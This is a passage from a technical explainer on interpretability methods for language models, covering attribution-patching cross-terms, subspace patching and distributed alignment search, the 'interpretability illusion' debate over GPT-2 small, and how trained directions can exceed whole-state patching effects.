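$$\hat\Delta_A + \hat\Delta_B + \tfrac12\,\delta_A^\top H_{AA}\,\delta_A + \tfrac12\,\delta_B^\top H_{BB}\,\delta_B + \delta_A^\top H_{AB}\,\delta_B$$

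The first two terms are the ordinary attribution-patching estimates, and the next two are the curvature corrections for each component alone. The last term, the *cross-term*, approximates the interaction. $H_{AB}$ measures how the gradient for one component changes when the other component changes.

For $Y = 2A + M + A \cdot M$, with both values going from 1 to 0, the gradient estimates are −3 and −2. Each is exact for its component, and the corrections are zero, because the output is linear in each component separately. The reliability score is therefore zero, which indicates perfect estimates. But the estimates sum to −5, while the effect of changing both components together is −4. The cross-term, (−1) × 1 × (−1) = +1, accounts for the difference.

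Zhang and Wang leave the cross-terms out because they don't affect the ranking of components that are patched one at a time. They acknowledge that the terms do affect scores for whole circuits, and that the computation needed to calculate them all would grow with the square of the number of components. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete causal account would still need a run for every subset of components, since pairs can't capture interactions among three or more.

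Cross-terms also fail where the output is flat. Suppose an OR gate computes the smaller of 1 and $A + B$, and both inputs are 1. A slight change in either input, or in both, leaves the output at 1, so the gradients, corrections and cross-term are all zero. But removing both inputs lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients can detect this effect if both inputs move to 0 together, because the output starts to fall halfway along the path. Each input then gets a score of −0.5, which is the Shapley value with the opposite sign.

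The same is true in the example with $A$ and $M$, where the scores are −2.5 and −1.5.

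## Measuring the contribution of a subspace

Training doesn't force a network to keep each piece of information in a single head or neuron, so heads and neurons may be the wrong parts to divide an effect among. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single fact about the input can be spread over many neurons or heads. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal in GPT-2 small that records whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. They could control the model's answer in about 48% of cases by changing one direction in the output of layer 8's whole attention block, but in 0% by changing a direction in any single head of that layer.

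Many researchers therefore measure the contribution of a *direction*, which is a fixed weighted combination of a component's numbers, or of a *subspace*, which is everything that one or more directions span. The features in attribution graphs are based on the same idea.

### Removing or swapping one direction

Let $a$ be an activation vector and $v$ a direction of length 1. The dot product $v^\top a$, the projection, measures how much of $a$ lies along $v$. *Directional ablation* removes that part and leaves everything at right angles to it alone:

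$$a_{\text{ablated}} = a - (v^\top a)\,v$$

*Subspace patching* replaces it with the value from a run on another input, whose activation is $a'$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v^\top a' - v^\top a)\,v$$

For a subspace of several directions, $V$ holds perpendicular unit vectors in its columns, and the patched activation is $a + VV^\top(a' - a)$.

For example, if $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $a = (2, 1)$ and $a' = (1, 3)$, the projections are 2 and 3. Ablation gives $(2, 1) - 2v = (0.8, -0.6)$, and patching gives $(2, 1) + 1v = (2.6, 1.8)$. Swapping the whole component would set the first neuron to 1, its value in the other run, but patching the subspace sets it to 2.6, a value it had in neither run.

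The length of $v$ also matters. If $v$ were half as long, both the projection and the vector it multiplies would be halved, and the formulas would make only a quarter of the intended change.

### Where the direction comes from

Some methods choose the direction from activations and labels alone. The simplest is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation on one class of input from the average on another. A linear *probe* is a classifier trained to predict a concept from the activation, and its weights also define a direction. Neither method checks whether later components use the direction. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) cite a model in which a probe can detect the moral framing of a question, but the direction has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

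Other methods train the direction to change the output. The best known is *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed. It starts from a small program that might describe what the network does. Bau Lab's *Distributed Alignment Search* uses a program that checks whether a number lies between two bounds. One variable, $P$, records whether the number is above the lower bound, and another, $Q$, records whether it is below the upper one. Suppose the program returns "true" on one input. A second input has bounds of 5 and 8 and the number 9.3, so $P$ is true and $Q$ is false. Copying $P$ from the second input to the first leaves the result at "true", but copying $Q$ changes it to "false". DAS uses gradient descent to find a subspace of the network's activations that gives the same results when swapped between the same inputs. The usual score is *interchange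 accuracy*, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's.

### A network with three hidden neurons

A trained direction can pass this test without carrying the signal in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

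The neuron $h_1$ follows the input but is *causally disconnected*, meaning it has no connection to the output. The neuron $h_2$ is *dormant*, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output with a weight of 2 if it changed. Only $h_3$ passes the input on to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 3. The hidden vectors for these runs are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Patching $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1, while patching $h_3$ alone changes it to 3. We can also patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$. The hidden vectors' projections onto $v$ are $1/\sqrt 2$ and $3/\sqrt 2$, so patching adds $\sqrt 2\, v = (1, 1, 0)$. The hidden vector becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output is $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$.

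Patching this direction has the same effect on the output as patching $h_3$. This happens because $h_1$ differs between the two inputs, and the patch spreads that difference across $h_1$ and $h_2$. The output then changes through $h_2$, which stays constant in ordinary runs.

The result depends on treating the three neurons as the natural axes. Makelov and colleagues point out that we could rotate the axes so that $v$ becomes one of them. The same network would then appear to send its input through $v$, and $h_3$ would be a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP with the residual stream that bypasses it. They argue against mixing the two because different kinds of component seem to do different jobs.

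### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

In the name task, the MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition heads, which signal the position of the name to avoid, and the heads that copy the right name. Wang and colleagues found no significant role for this MLP, but Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in its 3,072 neurons.

They patched between "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with the first two names exchanged. "Mary" is right in both cases, but the name to avoid is in a different position. If a direction carries the position, patching it should make the model avoid "Mary" and answer "John". They trained the direction on several hundred pairs and tested it on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. A fall of 100% in the table brings the logit difference to zero, and anything above that usually reverses the preference:

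| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answer changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the copying heads don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

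The −8% is a rise, so patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. (The caption in the conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), mistakenly describes the scale the other way round.)

The second row shows their main test for the problem. The matrix that turns the MLP's 3,072 neurons into its 768-number output has a *null space* of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes within it can't affect anything later in the network. They split the trained direction into a part inside the null space and a part outside it, then patched along the second part alone. If the direction were faithful to the network's computation, leaving out the null-space part shouldn't matter much. In the MLP, leaving it out removed most of the patch's effect. In the residual stream, where they counted dimensions that don't affect the copying heads' queries as disconnected,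 leaving out the disconnected part made little difference.

They ran several further checks on the MLP direction:

- The order of the names separated the activations much more clearly along the null-space part than along the part that reaches the output.
- The MLP's ordinary output hardly depended on name order in the direction that most affects the copying heads' attention. After the patch, it depended on it strongly, and with the opposite sign.
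- Subspaces of 100 dimensions behaved the same way. Splitting each of their directions into its two parts, and patching the parts separately, reduced the fall from 62% to 17%.
- They trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the change it caused to the real MLP's output. The logit difference fell even more than with the real weights.

The last result suggests that the effect comes from the MLP's location, since any MLP there receives the position signal and writes to a stream that the copying heads read. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

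They found the same pattern when they trained directions to replace one fact with another in GPT-2 XL, for example to make it output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. They also showed that each of these patches corresponds to a small edit of the MLP's output weights. This may explain why editing a fact can succeed in layers that don't seem to store it.

### The case against calling it an illusion

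Wu and colleagues accept the measurements but reject the word "illusion". They consider finding a direction that changes the output in the intended way to be a discovery about the network's distributed representations, even if part of that direction lies in a null space. Inputs move activations along certain directions, and there is no reason to expect these to avoid the dimensions that the next matrix ignores. In the three-neuron network, the inputs move the hidden vector along (1, 0, 1), and nine tenths of that direction's squared length is in the null space. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula $x - x + x$, which copies its input in two ways, and see no need to call either of them false.

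They also argue that the null-space test rejects $h_3$, the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), so $h_3$ splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along the second part from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

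This 20% comes from using a vector that is too short. The squared length of (0, 0.4, 0.2) is 0.2, so the formula makes only a fifth of the intended change. If we rescale the vector to length 1, the output is 5 and the whole effect remains. Wu and colleagues say that the original code did rescale the vectors and that this makes the loss larger, but here it removes the loss entirely. But the direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also keeps its whole effect after rescaling, because its effective part points along (0, 2, 1) too. Without rescaling, it would keep 40%, twice as much as $h_3$. So neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions in this network. The test can distinguish such directions in GPT-2 small, where the MLP's output matrix responds to 768 dimensions instead of one.

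They criticize the metric used in the name experiment. They think an interchange accuracy of 4.2%, in a model that gets about 92% of the answers right, looks like a failure to find anything. In their own work on another model, they report values around 85%. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when nothing important has changed. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the rest, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

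That can happen, but the average logit difference here was about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.5 logits. Makelov and colleagues also argue that accuracy is a poor measure for one component among several, since three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. The low accuracy doesn't really support Wu and colleagues' broader position either. If training the direction didn't uncover any structure, theasserted result isn't a discovery about distributed representations in this MLP. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that the MLP "carr[ies] hardly any information" about name position, and got 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8. The two sides largely agree on what the MLP does in this task.

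Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to produce one known answer, and many directions could probably do that. Wu and colleagues say that researchers should train on many examples and test on others, because generalisation would be evidence of a more interesting structure. But the name experiment already met this standard. Its direction had an effect on new names and templates, and the null-space test still found a problem with it. The conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which adds Geiger as an author, says that the problem seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

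### How a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Much of this dispute is about what a direction's effect should be compared with. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing it with *whole-state patching*, which copies the entire activation at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect depends only on the network and the two inputs.

Comparing the two can give a strange result. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the trained direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7% and the whole vector by only 123.6%, although the whole vector contains the direction. To see how this is possible, let $\Delta = a' - a$ be the change in the activation and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to it. If we ignore curvature, the effects are

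$$\text{whole state: } w^\top \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{direction } d\text{: } (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

The effects of the directions in any complete set of perpendicular unit directions add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

In the three-neuron network, the sum is exact because the network is linear. For the change from 1 to 3, the effects are +2 for $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$, −2 for $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ and +2 for $h_3$. They add up to +2, the effect of the whole state. In the layer 8 MLP, the fall is 46.7% for the trained direction and −8% for the whole MLP, so if the approximation holds there, the rest of the MLP contributes −54.7%.

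Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that this reflects a real signal in the MLP that an opposite signal normally cancels. It would be surprising for strong signals to cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another, and the experiment with random weights suggests that the pair exists regardless of what the MLP has learned.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example that shows why no separate opposing mechanism is needed. Suppose the input changes the state by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the gradient is $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching only the direction of the change, (1, 0). But patching the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207. It moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input doesn't change. Patching the perpendicular direction moves the state back by the same amount along that coordinate and has an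 effect of −0.207.

If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, the whole state has no effect, yet the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, with a disconnected first coordinate and a dormant second one. The excess and the illusion therefore have the same geometry, and they differ in the angle between the change in the state and the gradient. With an angle $\theta$ below 90°, and if all pairs of inputs share the same gradient direction, the largest possible effect of one direction is

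$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{whole-state effect}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This gives 1.21 at 45° and 1.5 at 60°.

### What training for a larger effect selects

Whether a trained direction has an excess depends on its training objective. DAS commonly uses cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer approaches 1. A direction with a larger effect almost always has a lower loss, even if its effect exceeds that of changing the whole input. Training therefore moves towards the halfway direction.

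Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this on the final vector at the last position, which they call the *readout*. Copying all of it has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input, because nothing else reaches the output. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, and at that angle the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole-state effect.

They trained single directions in fourteen models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 90 tasks. When the training loss was cross-entropy, the direction's effect was significantly larger than the whole-state effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median ratio of the direction's effect to the whole-state effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 across models. They then trained again from the same initial directions and changed only the loss, to the squared difference between the two effects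 on each pair. The resulting directions' effects differed from the whole-state effect by a median of 3.0%.

As expected, a loss with a target produces an effect near that target. Both directions exist in the same vector, so the size of a trained effect partly reflects the experimenter's choice of loss. Testing on new examples doesn't solve this problem, because the excess can generalise too. On the name task with new templates, the cross-entropy directions still had a larger effect than the whole state in all 13 cases with two fixed names.

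Another possible explanation is that the whole state includes a second feature that counteracts the one under study. In some of the grammar tasks, for example, the two sentences had different subject nouns, and one was singular and the other plural. When the researchers changed only whether the noun was singular or plural, the median ratios were still between 1.20 and 2.14.

### Directions inside the network

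At earlier layers, copying one position's state usually has only part of the effect of changing the input, so researchers have to measure the reference at each place. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six models with up to about a billion parameters. At 16,489 of these places, directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state, by a median of 14% of the effect of changing the whole input.

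At 4,300 places, the trained direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Patching each place together with another region of the same layer, in case it worked only in combination, did not change this result. Most of the effects at these places were small, with a median of 4% of the full effect.

Attention accounts for much of the excess. A later head may put almost no weight on a position in an ordinary run, and copying the whole state there may not change that. A trained direction can move the state far enough along the direction the head reads to raise that weight. When the researchers froze the attention weights, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect.

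The choice of target matters more here than at the readout. When the squared-error loss targeted the effect of changing the whole input, the effect of the directions still exceeded the whole-state effect at most places, by a median of 9% of the full effect. Removing most of this excess required targeting the whole-state effect at each place, which must therefore be measured first.

Published comparisons have the same problem. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate grammatical information, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching. The other methods, which don't train on the effect, mostly score no higher than whole-state patching. Accuracy may not show this difference, because if patching the whole state changes every answer, a direction with twice the effect gets the same accuracy. This matters for benchmarks such as MIB, where Mueller and colleagues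 also test methods for locating concepts, mostly by how often the answer changes as intended.

### Reporting a trained effect beside the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, alone or together with one other region of the layer, and give a confidence interval.
2. Report the trained direction's effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, don't count the excess as stronger evidence about the place.
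3. If the reference isn't reliably above zero, don't treat the direction's effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B as multiples of the effect of changing the whole input. The first three rows are for a review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the last is for a prompt about how a speaker feels after a doctor mentions vaccination.

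| Place | Trained direction | Whole state | Trained direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

A map of the trained effects would make "cherished" at layer 10 look more important than "sweet" at layer 2, but the whole-state effects reverse that order. The excess at "cherished" runs almost entirely through attention, which is impossible at the readout because no attention head comes later.

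The reference can also miss information that reaches the output only through three or more regions together, or through the earlier tokens of a region. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only swaps between inputs, so their figures don't apply to directional ablation or to *steering*, where an experimenter adds a direction to change a model's behaviour. Many of the directions used for ablation and steering are differences of means, which showed little or no excess in the swaps.

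More importantly, the check tests the size of a direction's effect, not whether it is the right direction. The direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$ passes with a ratio of 1 because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The residual direction in GPT-2 small has a ratio of about 1.14, so part of its effect is excess, even though Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the network uses it.

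### When a subspace carries a concept

When researchers say that a direction "carries" name position, most readers will take them to mean that later components get the name order from that direction in ordinary runs. A successful swap can't establish this by itself, however accurate it is and however well it generalises. It does support two other claims the researchers might mean, that activations along the direction depend on the order of the names and that changing those activations changes the answer, but both are also true of the disconnected-and-dormant directions.

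Separate evidence supports the claim that the residual direction in GPT-2 small carries name position. Makelov and colleagues found that only the S-Inhibition heads write different amounts along it depending on the order of the names. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects where the copying heads attend, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So known heads write and read the signal there, and patching the whole stream at that point changes the answer more often than not. However, the 140.7% should not be taken as the amount this direction contributes.

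The MLP direction has no such support. An experimenter can use it to influence the model's choice of name, which may be enough for steering, but this influence isn't evidence that the model itself uses the direction to make that choice.
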